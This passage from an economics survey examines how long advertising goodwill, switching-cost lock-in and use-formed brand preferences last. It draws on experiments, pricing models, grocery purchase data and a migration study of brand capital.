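These results depend partly on an assumption about depreciation. The main analysis sets weekly retention at 0.9, similar to the value in earlier work, and doesn't estimate it. (The paper uses δ for retention, so its δ of 0.9 means a loss of 10% a week here.) The researchers also repeated the analysis with other values:

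| Weekly retention | Half-life | Median elasticity | Mean elasticity | Indistinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.002 | 0.003 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1 week | 0.005 | 0.006 | 66% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 weeks | 0.006 | 0.012 | 64% |
| 0.9 (main analysis) | 6.6 weeks | 0.014 | 0.023 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 weeks | 0.015 | 0.028 | 67% |
| 1 | no decay for a year | 0.007 | 0.014 | 70% |
| Estimated for each brand | varies | 0.009 | 0.012 | 51% |

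The median elasticity is about six times as high with a retention rate of 0.95 as with a rate of zero, but it is small at every rate in the table. The researchers chose a rate that is among the most favourable to advertising.

For the last row, the researchers tried retention rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that best fitted each brand's sales. This method can't identify the retention rate for a brand whose advertising has no effect, because the sales equation multiplies goodwill by the elasticity. If the elasticity is zero, every retention rate fits equally well. The chosen rate is then due to chance, and the researchers note that it will probably be 0 or 1. Two thirds of the brands had elasticities indistinguishable from zero, so these data provide little evidence about how fast the effect of television advertising fades.

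The study would also miss goodwill that lasts for many years. It counts only the past 52 weeks of advertising, and its controls for each store's usual sales remove any permanent effect of older campaigns. Even goodwill with a half-life of 6.6 weeks is hard to study this way, because it changes slowly. After the controls, the typical brand's weekly advertising still varied by 41% of its average, but its stock of goodwill varied by only 3%. The brands studied were also mostly established products, and new ones may have more to gain from advertising.

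### What experiments find

In the 1980s, American researchers could send different commercials to different households on the same cable system. Lodish and colleagues (1995) summarised such randomised experiments for 141 brands. The average elasticity for established products was 0.05, roughly twice the mean that Shapiro and colleagues found. This difference would fit television advertising having become less effective since then. Each experiment had at most about 3,000 households, so the individual results were probably imprecise, but the average doesn't depend on assumptions about why firms advertised where they did.

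Lodish's team also followed 42 campaigns that had each lasted a year and raised sales. According to *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017), these campaigns produced about as many extra sales over the next two years as they had in the first. If the effect faded at a constant rate, that implies a half-life of about five months. Campaigns that didn't raise sales in their first year had no such later benefit.

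Online advertising allows much larger experiments. Johnson and colleagues analysed 432 of them on Google's display network, which places advertisements on other companies' websites. The experiments reached an average of four million users each. The advertisements raised visits to the advertiser's site by a median of 17%, but little of this effect lasted after the campaigns ended. Among 89 campaigns with a reasonably clear effect and four weeks of later data, the median campaign's extra visits after it ended equalled 2.9% of its extra visits while it ran. The mean was 16.4%, because a few campaigns had much larger lasting effects. When the study counted visitors instead of visits, the median was zero.

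In about a third of the campaigns, people who had seen the advertisements visited less than the control group after the campaign ended, probably because it had merely brought their visits forward. The goodwill model doesn't allow for this, since a stock of goodwill can't fall below zero. Another 58% of campaigns had a positive trend, and in about half of those the goodwill model fitted better than a straight line. The median retention rate in that half was 0.77 or 0.84 a day, depending on the statistical test used to select the campaigns, which gives a half-life of three or four days. The true half-lives may be somewhat longer, because the researchers lost track of users who deleted their cookies.

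Even with samples this large, it is hard to measure how much of a small effect remains. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) uses a newer method that directly estimates the fraction of an effect that remains after the advertisements stop. This method makes better use of the data than comparing the two groups again afterwards, but it still only works if there was an effect to begin with.

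The effects of some online campaigns have lasted longer. In *Does Retail Advertising Work?*, Lewis and Reiley matched more than a million customers of a large retailer to their Yahoo! accounts and randomly chose which of them would see the retailer's advertisements. The effect on purchases continued for weeks after the campaign. According to Johnson and colleagues, Sahni's experiments with advertisements on a restaurant search site imply a retention rate of about 0.9 a week.

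But those same experiments cast doubt on the goodwill model. In *Effect of temporal spacing between advertising exposures*, Sahni found that people were more likely to buy after seeing advertisements spread out over time than after seeing them close together, even when spreading them out meant showing some of them longer before the purchase. Under the goodwill model, showing an advertisement earlier can only weaken its effect on the purchase. Sahni attributes the result to people remembering spaced repetitions better.

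*Why Even Well-Known Brands Can't Stop Advertising* (Walsh 2026) describes a more recent paper by Sahni and Yang, which found a different departure from steady decay. On a single day, a popular website showed a car insurer's banner to three quarters of about 325,000 visitors and an unrelated public service message to the rest. The banner raised the chance of visiting the insurer's site that day from 0.2% to 0.8%. The effect faded within days but later returned, and its total over the next three months equaled the first day's effect. A goodwill model with a retention rate of 0.5 a day could produce the same total, but nearly all the later visits would come in the first week.

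Sahni and Yang think the insurer's advertisement made its rivals harder to remember. Visits to competitors didn't change on the day the advertisement ran but fell by 11% the next day. The banner also worked better where competitors had recently advertised on television, presumably because their advertisements had made the insurer harder to remember. If this is right, a brand's goodwill may fade partly because other firms are advertising, so δ would depend on what rivals do. Mercer, in *Auto Insurance*, points out that the main evidence comes from one day on one website in 2015. People also shop for car insurance only occasionally, which might explain why the effect came back.

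The delay can be much longer when the buyer is a business. In *Long Lags and Large Returns*, Thomas, Goic and Kalyanam ran a multiyear experiment with online advertisements for electronic components. First purchases came one to five months after the advertisement, and repeat purchases came after five to twelve months or longer. Each dollar of advertising brought in about $12 of revenue (95% confidence interval $4.80 to $24.50). An experiment that stopped after four weeks would have missed most of this revenue.

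Effects can also grow if the cause stays in place. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects evidence from technology companies, cites an experiment in which the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements its listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. If listeners' reactions build up the way goodwill does, this implies a half-life of at least two months. However, these are reactions to the amount of advertising on a service, and they may not last as long as an advertisement's effect on the brand it promotes.

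### The estimates as half-lives

The table converts these results to half-lives. For Clarke and Leone it assumes that an effect has "ended" when 90% of it has occurred.

| Evidence | Rate or duration | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Palda, Peles and Telser, firms | 15–50% lost a year | 1 to 4.3 years |
| Lambin, European brands | about 50% lost a year | 1 year |
| Brown, cigarettes | about 60% lost a year | 9 months |
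| Thomas, soft drinks and cigarettes | 80% or more lost a year | 5 months or less |
| Clarke, survey | 3–15 months | 0.9 to 4.5 months |
| Leone, survey | 6–9 months | 1.8 to 2.7 months |
| Lodish, successful television campaigns | as much again in two years | about 5 months |
| Shapiro and colleagues, television | 10% lost a week (assumed) | 6.6 weeks |
| Sahni, restaurant search | about 10% lost a week | about 6.6 weeks |
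| Johnson and colleagues, display advertisements that fit the model | 16–23% lost a day | 3 to 4 days |

The older figures at the top are the least reliable, since most of them come from annual data and don't fully separate advertising from other reasons for steady sales. The last row covers only campaigns with a lasting positive effect, so it overstates how long the effect of a typical display campaign lasts. For ordinary consumer goods, a half-life of a few weeks to a few months seems the most reasonable estimate, if the advertising works at all.

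When goodwill fades this quickly, a firm's patience hardly affects its advertising budget. If goodwill depreciates by 10% a week, interest of 5% a year makes up about 1% of the cost of holding it. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated a half-life of 26 years for experience with a brand, which is far longer than any in the advertising evidence.

### Advertising and loyalty

Advertising might still have a lasting effect if it made existing customers more loyal, so that fewer of them left when a rival cut its price. The older studies in Bagwell's survey offer only weak support for this. Lambin found that buyers in most markets tended to stay with their brands, but this tendency was no stronger where brands advertised heavily. Demand for heavily advertised brands was somewhat less sensitive to price, though most of these results were statistically weak. Boulding, Lee and Staelin (1994) found clearer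 evidence that advertising made later demand less price-sensitive, though this evidence was for firms that already charged more than their industry's average.

Other economists looked at market shares, reasoning that loyal customers should keep them stable. Telser found in 1964 that shares were less stable where firms advertised more, and several later studies agreed. A year earlier, Gort had reported the opposite for the largest American manufacturers, whose shares changed less in industries where products differed more. The two results could both hold if, as Caves and Porter proposed, advertising campaigns disturb market shares while established differences between brands protect them.

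Eckard (1991) found that the market shares of cigarette brands and firms became more stable after the 1970 US ban on television advertising for cigarettes. If advertising had been keeping smokers loyal, shares should have become less stable without it. The leading brands had been losing share before the ban, and afterwards their shares held steady. Goodwill from earlier campaigns might have protected them for a time, but it hadn't stopped them from losing share while they could still advertise on television. It seems more likely that television advertising had helped smaller brands win customers from larger ones. Market shares are only an indirect measure of loyalty, though, because a brand's share can stay the same even if many customers switch brands.

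More recent work suggests that loyalty may make advertising effective. *Ads as Cues* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2025) models advertisements as reminders. People more easily remember products they consume often, so a reminder should work best on people who already buy the brand habitually. Data from 20 heavily advertised product categories support this prediction. Such an advertisement depends on a habit that earlier purchases created, and it could raise sales for years without making anyone like the product more.

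## How does a low price today buy captive demand tomorrow?

A firm can also invest in future demand by charging a low price at first, which economists call penetration pricing. Switching costs then help it keep the customers it has gained. Examples of these costs in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) include the trouble of moving a bank account and the time it takes to learn a different computer program.

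### Two purchases

Suppose two firms sell identical products that cost *c* to make. A customer buys one unit this year and another next year, and would lose *s* by switching suppliers in between. Neither firm can commit today to next year's price.

It is easiest to start with next year. The rival is willing to sell for as little as *c*. The customer's current supplier can therefore charge almost *c* + *s*, because a customer who left would save *s* on the price and lose *s* by switching. The supplier makes a profit of *s*, which is worth γ*s* today. This year both firms want that profit, so they undercut each other until the loss on the first sale cancels it:

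first price = *c* − γ*s*, second price = *c* + *s*.

If *c* is £10, *s* is £4 and γ is 0.9, the customer pays £6.40 this year and £14 next year. The firm loses £3.60 this year and makes £4 next year, which is worth £3.60 today, so it breaks even. The customer pays no more or less overall, because the two purchases cost £6.40 + 0.9 × £14 = £19 in today's money, the same as if both firms always charged £10.

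Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, start their survey of the theory with a version of this model that has no discounting. They point out that the customer doesn't need to know the price will rise. Someone who looks only at this year's price still gets the £6.40, because the firms have looked ahead and bid away next year's profit.

British insurers followed the same pattern with cheap first policies, except that customers who left early kept the discount, while those who stayed could repay it several times over in later premiums.

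### How customers can still lose

The customer's foresight matters once the firms differ. Suppose firm A's cost of making the product will fall to £8 next year, while firm B's stays at £10. If A has the customer by then, it can charge £14, which is B's cost plus the switching cost. If B has the customer, it can charge only £12, because A could undercut anything higher. A customer who looks ahead will choose A only if its first price is at least £1.80 lower (£2 next year, discounted). B can go as low as £8.20 this year, so A has to charge £6.40, and the customer again pays £19 in total. A customer who ignores next year will accept A's offer at just under £8.20 and pay £20.80 in total.

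The high second price also causes waste when customers can choose how much to buy. Suppose a printer owner would buy ten ink cartridges a year at £10 each, the cost of making them, and one fewer for each pound added to the price. If switching to another make of printer would cost the owner £32, the manufacturer can charge £14 per cartridge. The owner then buys six cartridges and is £32 worse off than at £10, but the manufacturer makes only £24. Even if competition forces the manufacturer to return all £24 through a cheaper printer, the owner is still £8 worse off, because they go without ink that was worth more to them than it cost to make. Cheap printers cause some waste as well. Klemperer notes that people may buy a better printer than they need and then use it too little.

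The manufacturer may not hand the money back at all. Farrell and Klemperer observe that a very low introductory price can attract people who will leave as soon as it ends, and that firms may spend their expected profits on marketing instead. Customers then lose from switching costs even though the firms gain nothing. A firm can also exploit captive customers by letting quality decline, since quality is harder to specify in a contract than price.

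### When customers see the rise coming

In the example with firms A and B, foresight protected the customer. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, shows that it can also raise prices. His model again has two firms and two periods, but the products differ somewhat, so some people prefer one and some the other. A firm that wins more customers in the first period charges more in the second, because it has more captive customers to profit from. Customers know that a firm offering a discount now will be bigger and more expensive next year, so the discount attracts fewer of them than it would if they could leave freely. Both firms therefore have less reason to offer one.

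Prices are lower in the first period than in the second because firms still benefit from gaining market share. But prices in both periods may be higher than they would be without switching costs.

Switching costs do not always raise later prices. *Who Pays for Switching Costs?* (Arie and Grieco, 2014) describes a case Klemperer considered in which people's tastes in the second period are unrelated to their tastes in the first. In that case, switching costs lowered the first-period price and left the second-period price unchanged.

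Klemperer's result depends on firms being unable to commit to future prices. If they could contract for every later purchase, they would compete on the total price, and Farrell and Klemperer note that in the simplest case switching costs would then give them no market power. With commitment, switching costs can even benefit customers. In a 1984 model by Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, each firm sets its price permanently, while customers are unsure what they will like later. Because switching costs will probably keep customers with today's choice, they have more reason to consider a permanent price difference and less reason to consider a passing taste. This makes price cuts more attractive to firms, and prices fall.

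Farrell and Klemperer conclude that people's response to a price cut depends on whether they expect it to outlast their current tastes. If they expect the firm to return to its usual price next year, switching costs make them respond less to the cut. If they expect the firm to charge even more than usual, as in Klemperer's model, they respond even less.

### One price for old and new customers

Most firms expect to be in business for more than two periods. Farrell and Klemperer describe a market in which new firms can enter every year and each customer has a probability φ of still needing the product a year later. New customers pay *c* − φγ*s*, and existing customers pay *s* more than that. If every customer stays in the market (φ = 1), the earlier figures again give a first price of £6.40, but existing customers now pay only £10.40. The firm could charge them £14 in the two-period example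 because a rival had no later year in which to recover a discount. Here rivals offer £6.40 every year, and the firm earns back its £3.60 at 40p a year. If a fifth of customers leave the market each year, the two prices are £7.12 and £11.12. The customer list depreciates by 20% a year, so the firm invests less in each customer and must recover its money faster.

These firms can tell old customers from new ones, or else specialise in one group. A supermarket brand, by contrast, charges everyone the same for a carton of juice, and British insurers can no longer charge extra for renewals. If a firm with a single price lowers it to invest in new customers, it also gives its captive customers a discount they didn't need, and if it raises the price to earn more from captive customers, it puts off new ones.

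In a 1988 model by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, two firms take turns attracting new customers. The firm with captive customers charges them a high price, while its rival offers a lower price to attract newcomers. The rival doesn't have to cut its price far, because the other firm isn't competing for them. Both firms make a profit, even though their products are identical apart from the switching cost.

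Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer studied the case without sales in 1992. In their model, two firms each set an intermediate price every period, and a firm charges more the larger its share of last period's customers. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat cat" effect. The larger firm concentrates on profiting from its existing customers and loses new ones to the smaller firm, so market shares quickly even out. Both firms then still charge more than they would without switching costs, partly because of the foresight that Klemperer had identified and partly because each has less reason to stop its rival from growing, since a bigger rival will charge more. Prices are lower if firms are more patient or the market is growing faster, because new customers are then worth more.

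For some time this was close to the standard view, and Farrell and Klemperer still concluded in their survey that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. But Beggs and Klemperer had assumed switching costs so high that nobody ever switches.

### When switching costs lower prices

*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) dropped that assumption. In its simplest model, two firms with different products compete for one customer, whose tastes vary randomly between periods. The customer sometimes switches, sometimes stays and sometimes buys nothing. Each product costs 0.50 to make.

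| Switching cost | Current supplier's price | Rival's price | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0 | 2.18 |

The current supplier raises its price a little because the customer is locked in, but the rival cuts its price a lot to win the customer over. At a switching cost of 2, the customer buys from the rival 28% of the time, so the average price paid falls. At a switching cost of 5, the rival makes the sale only 6% of the time even though it gives the product away, so the average is close to the current supplier's price, which has gone up. When the model assumes that firms ignore the future, and so have no reason to invest in winning customers, the average price rises at every level of switching costs.

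*Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* (Cabral, 2012) proves that the average price follows this U-shape for a wide range of assumptions about tastes, and explains why it falls at first. A small switching cost lets the current supplier charge slightly more and forces the rival to charge slightly less, by the same amount. Each makes the sale about half the time, so the changes nearly cancel. But the customer is now worth more to whichever firm wins the sale, so both cut their prices.

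In one of Cabral's examples, production is free, and both firms charge 0.50 when there are no switching costs. With a switching cost of 0.30, if the firms ignore the future, the current supplier charges 0.60 and the rival 0.40, and the average price paid is 0.52. If their discount factor is 0.9, they charge 0.42 and 0.22, and the average falls to 0.34. Even the current supplier, which is harvesting, then charges less than it would if customers could leave freely.

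The more alike the products are, the smaller the switching cost needed to raise prices. In Dubé and colleagues' model, if customers' tastes vary only a fifth as much as in the table, prices return to their original level at a switching cost of 1.5 instead of nearly 4. If the products are identical and the customer already has a supplier, any switching cost raises the price, because competition would otherwise push it down to the seller's cost. This helps explain why earlier models, many of which assumed identical products, so consistently predicted higher prices.

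Whether switching costs raise or lower prices depends on how patient firms and customers are. *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs* (Rhodes, 2013) assumes that both look ahead and that each firm charges all its customers the same price. Firms that care more about the future cut prices to gain customers, but customers who care more about the future respond less to those cuts, as in Klemperer's model. In units where the price without switching costs is 1, switching costs lower the long-run price if the firms' discount factor is above a threshold, which lies between *s*/2 and 3*s*/5 times the customers' discount factor. With *s* = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 for everyone, the price falls to about 0.92. If the firms' discount factor is instead 0.1, the price rises to about 1.02.

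The threshold is low because a firm gains its whole profit margin on a captive customer's next purchase, while the customer loses only the difference between the two firms' prices. Rhodes concludes that prices will usually fall unless customers are much more patient than firms. His proof covers switching costs up to roughly 60% of the price, so it doesn't contradict Beggs and Klemperer.

The models' results for unequal firms are also closer than they seem. In Rhodes's model, the larger firm charges more and sells to more than half the market, which raises the average price until the firms' shares even out. Switching costs can therefore raise prices for a while and lower them later. Fabra and García (2015), in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, reach the same conclusion for firms that charge all customers the same price. In an earlier version, they also say that switching costs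 slow the rate at which shares even out, and argue that regulators should worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets.

Arie and Grieco give a more exact condition, for small switching costs and customers who don't look ahead. If most of the people who are undecided about buying from a firm currently buy elsewhere, the firm has to compensate them for the cost of switching, so it will cut its price even if it cares nothing about the future. In a standard model of demand, a short-sighted firm is in this position when its market share is below the sum of the squares of all firms' shares. With three firms that have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, that sum is 0.38, so the two smaller firms cut their prices, and the leader would raise its own if it were short-sighted. But by Arie and Grieco's formula, the leader also cuts its price if its discount factor is above about 0.32. In a market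 with two very patient firms, the larger one cuts its price unless it has more than three quarters of the customers.

These results mostly assume that people's tastes change at random. If some people steadily prefer one product, its existing customers are mainly those people, and the seller has more reason to charge them a high price. Cabral shows that when a buyer strongly prefers one product, switching costs raise the average price unless the sellers are very patient.

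In Cabral's model, firms can charge new and existing customers different prices. A firm can therefore offer a discount to a rival's customers without giving one to its own, which makes it easier to invest in future demand. Fabra and García find that with this kind of price discrimination, higher switching costs make all consumers better off, however unequal the firms' market shares are. This is compatible with Cabral's result for a strongly preferred product, because a large share can come from earlier luck or from a better product. If a firm can set a separate price for new customers, a large share need not make it compete less hard for them, but a better product still lets it charge more.

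A lower price doesn't guarantee that customers gain, since some of them pay the switching cost and others stay with a product they no longer like best. In Cabral's model, a small switching cost benefits customers only if sellers are patient enough, and it always reduces the combined gains of customers and firms. Cabral argues that firms create switching costs anyway because each firm gains by imposing them on its own customers, whatever the other does, even though both firms earn less when both do it.

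### Orange juice and margarine

To find out which side of the U real products are on, Dubé and colleagues used household shopping records from a large Midwestern city from 1993 to 1995. The records covered 354 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 444 that bought margarine. They estimated switching costs mainly from what happened after temporary price cuts. If a household tries a different brand at a discount and keeps buying it after the price goes back up, the first purchase seems to have affected the later ones. They also allowed for wide differences in households' tastes, because otherwise a household that had always preferred one brand would look captive.

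The average switching cost was 19% of the price for orange juice and 13% for margarine. For 5% of households, it was above about 60%. The researchers then put these estimates into a model of competing firms and calculated the resulting prices. To keep the calculation manageable, they grouped the households into a few types and, for orange juice, considered only Tropicana and Minute Maid.

In both markets, prices were lower than they would have been without switching costs. Rhodes reports a reduction of 3% to 6% in the study's published version, from 2009. Doubling the estimated switching costs didn't reverse the result, and orange juice prices rose above their original level only when the costs were about three times the estimate.

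The study calculates these prices, so it shows what forward-looking firms should charge customers like these, but it doesn't test whether orange juice makers do so. It suggests that the result also applies to mobile phone contracts and frequent-flyer programmes, because the result can hold when switching costs are four times as high. That seems too optimistic, since four times the average estimate for orange juice is still only about three quarters of the price of a carton.

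The study also offers some evidence that the firms had changed what people wanted. The researchers compared a version of their model in which a household loses something when it changes brand with one in which it gets extra enjoyment from the brand it bought last time. Prices fell in both, but firms' profits fell in the first and rose in the second, because people who enjoy a product more are more willing to buy it at any given price. The second version fitted the data better. However, the two versions differ only in how loyalty affects the decision to buy nothing, and a shopper who saves time by repeating last week's choice could look much the same in the data as one whose tastes had changed.

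Estimates for other products vary widely. Rhodes cites one of $116 for American car insurance, or 20% of a typical customer's annual spending, and others of 32% for cable television and 52% for satellite. If the firms in these markets are roughly equal in size, his model implies that switching costs like these lower prices. But Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate of $3.43 for breakfast cereal, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereals seems unlikely to be that much more trouble than changing orange juice, so much of the difference probably comes from the methods used. That difference is large enough to move a product from one side of the U to the other.

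### Portable phone numbers

A more direct test is to see how prices change when switching costs change. Until 1993, an American business could not keep its toll-free 800 number if it switched phone companies. It had usually printed the number on its advertisements and stationery, so switching was expensive. On 1 May 1993, toll-free numbers became portable. The rules also required phone companies to charge new and existing customers the same price if their needs were similar.

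Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* examined 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Only some included toll-free services, and customers had always been able to keep their numbers for the other services. Once customers could also keep their toll-free numbers when switching carriers, prices fell by 7.8% on the contracts with toll-free services and didn't change significantly on the others. Toll-free calls made up only about a third of the typical contract, so Viard estimates that the price of toll-free service itself fell by about 14%. Prices for toll-free service sold separately fell by a similar amount, both at AT&T and at its main rival, MCI.

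Nearly half of the 7.8% fall came after the government had decided on portability but before it took effect. Viard takes this as a sign that customers were looking ahead. They knew they would soon be free to leave, so they no longer had to worry that a discount would be followed by higher prices. If customers had been short-sighted, he argues, prices should have risen in the meantime, because AT&T had lost much of its reason to invest in new customers but could still charge high prices to its existing ones.

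Prices also fell more on larger contracts, whose holders probably had more to lose by changing their numbers. Toll-free minutes rose almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999, and in a market growing that quickly, firms should be especially keen to cut prices to win new customers. Easier switching could well have raised prices by making those customers less valuable. Prices fell instead, so the motive to harvest existing customers was evidently stronger than the motive to invest in new ones.

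This evidence fits Beggs and Klemperer's model well and is compatible with the newer ones. Rhodes suggests that toll-free numbers had much higher switching costs than groceries do, which would put them on the right-hand side of the U. The firms were also very unequal, with AT&T's market share falling from 80% to 67% over the period, and that alone could explain why switching costs had kept prices high. Viard's test can't separate the effect of high switching costs from that of unequal firms, because the market had both.

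Arie and Grieco describe a 2011 study by Park, which found that letting people keep their mobile numbers when they switched carriers lowered prices for heavy users but not for light users. Heavy users presumably had higher switching costs, so this roughly fits the U-shape.

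## How long do preferences formed by use last?

Folgers' share of coffee sales ranges from 16% to 59% across American cities. Someone who grows up in a Folgers city and moves to a Maxwell House city sees different prices, shelves and advertisements, but has already spent years drinking Folgers. Bronnenberg and colleagues used such moves to measure how long brand preferences last. A newcomer and a lifelong resident can shop in the same stores, so if they keep buying different brands, their pasts are probably the reason.

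### People who moved

The researchers had two years of grocery purchases, from 2006 to 2008, for households that scanned the barcode of everything they bought. A survey added where each shopper was born and when they had moved. The final sample covered 38,098 households and 238 product categories. More than a quarter of the households lived outside their birth state. In each category, the researchers took the two best-selling brands and calculated how often a household chose the leader.

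Suppose the leading brand gets 70% of these purchases in a shopper's birth state and 30% in the state the shopper moves to. Soon after the move, the shopper buys it about 46% of the time, so 60% of the gap has closed. The shopper's share then takes about 25 years to fall to 38%, and after 50 years it still differs measurably from that of lifelong residents. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the sudden change to local conditions, such as prices and availability, and the remaining 40% of the gap to preferences the shopper brought along.

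People who moved before the age of five still bought slightly more like people in their birth state, possibly because of their parents. But childhood didn't fix preferences, since people who moved after 25 also came to buy more like their new neighbours. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) describes an older survey with similar results. In 1941, Guest asked 813 schoolchildren for their favourite brands, and later reached a fifth of them again. Their new answers matched their original ones in 39% of cases after 12 years and in 26% after 20.

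### Brand capital

Bronnenberg and colleagues' model makes each choice a mixture of the present and the past:

*y* = α*μ* + (1 − α)*k*.

Here *y* is the chance that a shopper picks the leading brand over the runner-up, and *μ* is the same chance for someone who has never bought either brand, which depends on current conditions such as local prices, advertising and shelf space. Brand capital, *k*, is an average of how often the shopper chose the leader in each earlier year of life, with more weight on recent years. The estimated weight on current conditions, α, is 0.62. A year's experience loses 2.6% of its weight each year, which gives the half-life of 26 years.

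The version that Bronnenberg and colleagues published in 2012 still attributes 40% of the differences between states to brand preferences, and Bronnenberg and Dubé give its depreciation rate as 2.5% a year. Slides by Bronnenberg and colleagues report a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for this rate, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.7%. The half-life of preferences could therefore be as short as 15 years or longer than a human life.

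The half-life also describes only how a single year's experience wears off, and the preference itself fades at a different rate. Each year in the new state adds experience that dilutes the old, which speeds up the change. But newcomers keep buying their old brand more often than their neighbours do, which refills the stock and slows the change. The table shows how long the model takes to close half of the gap that remains just after the move. The middle column shows how long this would take if newcomers bought exactly what their neighbours buy from the first day, so that nothing refilled the stock.

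| Age at move | Years without refilling | Years with refilling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 30 | 17 | 29 |
| 50 | 21 | 35 |

Refilling adds 12 years for someone who moves at 30. Older people change more slowly because they have more past experience, so each new year is a smaller share of the total. The latest year makes up about 5% of a 30-year-old's brand capital but less than 4% of a 50-year-old's.

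### Were the movers different to begin with?

The study assumes that movers had the usual tastes of their home state before they left. If most people who moved to Maxwell House cities already liked Maxwell House, they would seem to have partly adjusted to local tastes as soon as they arrived.

A few households moved during the two years of the study, so the researchers could check what they had bought before moving. The 115 most recent movers had closed about 9% of the gap before they left. That is not statistically different from zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 21%, so this check can't rule out a modest difference.

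A second, more convincing test used 52 pairs of brands that had come onto the market since 1955. People who had moved before a pair existed bought the two brands in the same proportions as lifelong residents of their new state, however long ago they had moved. People who had moved afterwards converged slowly toward those proportions, as usual. If movers had simply kept a regional taste for, say, sweeter peanut butter, that taste should have affected their choice between new brands too.

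The researchers also needed to know how popular each brand had been when the movers still lived in their birth states. They used present market shares as a stand-in, which is a strong assumption for someone who left in 1960. To check it, they compared present shares in 27 categories with newspaper surveys from 1948 to 1968. Many individual shares had changed considerably, but the changes roughly cancelled out. On average, if a brand is now 10 percentage points more popular in one state than in another, it used to be about 8 points more popular there. The figure was 10 points among the states and categories with the most data, so the smaller number is probably due to sampling error.

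### Loyalty in short purchase records

Most studies of repeat buying cover only a year or two of each household's purchases. They look for state dependence, the effect of one purchase on the next. The main difficulty is that lasting differences between people can look just like it.

Suppose every household buys either brand A or brand B. Half prefer A and buy it 90% of the time, while the other half prefer B and buy A 10% of the time. Their past purchases don't affect their later ones. On average, a household that has just bought A will buy it again 82% of the time, while one that has just bought B will buy A next 18% of the time. A researcher who assumed that all households had the same tastes would wrongly conclude that buying A once raises the chance of buying it again by 64 percentage points.

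To avoid this mistake, researchers use temporary discounts, as in the orange juice study, to estimate each household's underlying tastes together with the effect of its last purchase. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) allowed tastes to vary widely between households and still found state dependence. They also ruled out the explanation that tastes had changed temporarily and stayed that way for several purchases. According to Bronnenberg and Dubé, the median effect for orange juice was worth 21% of the average price, and the estimate would have been more than twice as large if the study had ignored differences in taste.

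*Switching Beers?* (He and Siebert, 2021) found a similar figure for beer in Illinois, where the average switching cost was 20% of the price. The switching cost was higher for people with low incomes, even though they were also more sensitive to price.

A household's first recorded purchase is also hard to interpret. The household may have bought margarine brand A because it likes A or because it had bought A the time before, and the data don't go back far enough to tell. Some studies, including the one from 2010, assume that households start out with no loyalty, so they attribute to taste some repeat purchases that are really due to loyalty. Others treat the first observed brand as a matter of chance, which overstates the effect of loyalty.

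Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, instead estimated which brand each household was probably loyal to at the start of the data. In the 2010 study's margarine data, the estimated loyalty effect is 0.67 under the first assumption, 3.10 under the second, and 1.14 with the corrected method. People are also less sensitive to price under the corrected method than under the 2010 method, which roughly doubles the estimated money value of loyalty.

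A longer purchase record helps less than one might expect, because a household that never switches brands provides almost no evidence about whether taste or loyalty keeps it there. In a simulation based on real margarine purchases, 45% of households never left their first brand in 30 shopping trips.

### Brands that lead for generations

The loyalty in these models depends only on the last brand a household bought, so a single purchase of another brand ends it. Bronnenberg and Dubé argue that this loyalty is too weak to explain why the same brands stay popular for decades. Using the 2010 estimates for margarine, they attribute 54% of the influence on a household's choice to price, 40% to its lasting preference for particular brands, and 6% to loyalty. Doubling the loyalty effect, to allow for the later correction, would raise its share to only 12%.

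Researchers who study short purchase records take people's lasting liking for a brand as given. Bronnenberg and Dubé suggest that a lifetime of purchases may have produced part of that liking. If so, what other researchers call taste would include the brand capital from the migration study. The liking could also reflect real differences between products that the researchers didn't measure.

Brand leadership is less stable than a famous statistic suggests. In 1983, the trade magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 20 of the 25 leading brands of 1923 were still first in their categories and that the other five were still in the top five. In 2000, Peter Golder showed that those 25 were a selection, mostly of foods. Across all 100 categories in the original records, only 23% of the 1923 leaders were still first in 1997, and nearly half were in the top five.

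National figures can hide stability within regions, though. Bronnenberg and Dubé describe a study of six product categories where the order in which surviving brands entered a city, often a century earlier, predicted their current ranking there. In a larger set of categories, a brand's market share was on average 20 percentage points higher in its home city than in markets more than 2,500 miles away. These comparisons leave out the early brands that disappeared, so they can't show that being first is usually an advantage.

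The migration study's simulations suggest how brand capital could preserve a lead. If one brand has a market to itself for five years, an equally good rival needs 60% of the shelf space for just over a decade to catch up, or 75% for two years. This is like discounting its price by 15% for the decade or by more than 30% for the two years. After a 15-year head start, the rival would need 60% of the shelf space for 23 years.

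In another simulation, the leader starts with 75% of the market and random shocks affect both brands every year for a century. At the estimated depreciation rate, the leader's share ends within 10 percentage points of 75% in 72% of runs. If brand capital instead lost 78% of its value every year, this would happen in 22% of runs. Part of the stability comes from an assumption that shops give each brand space in proportion to its sales, so a popular brand is also easier to find.

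### Why advertising fades and experience lasts

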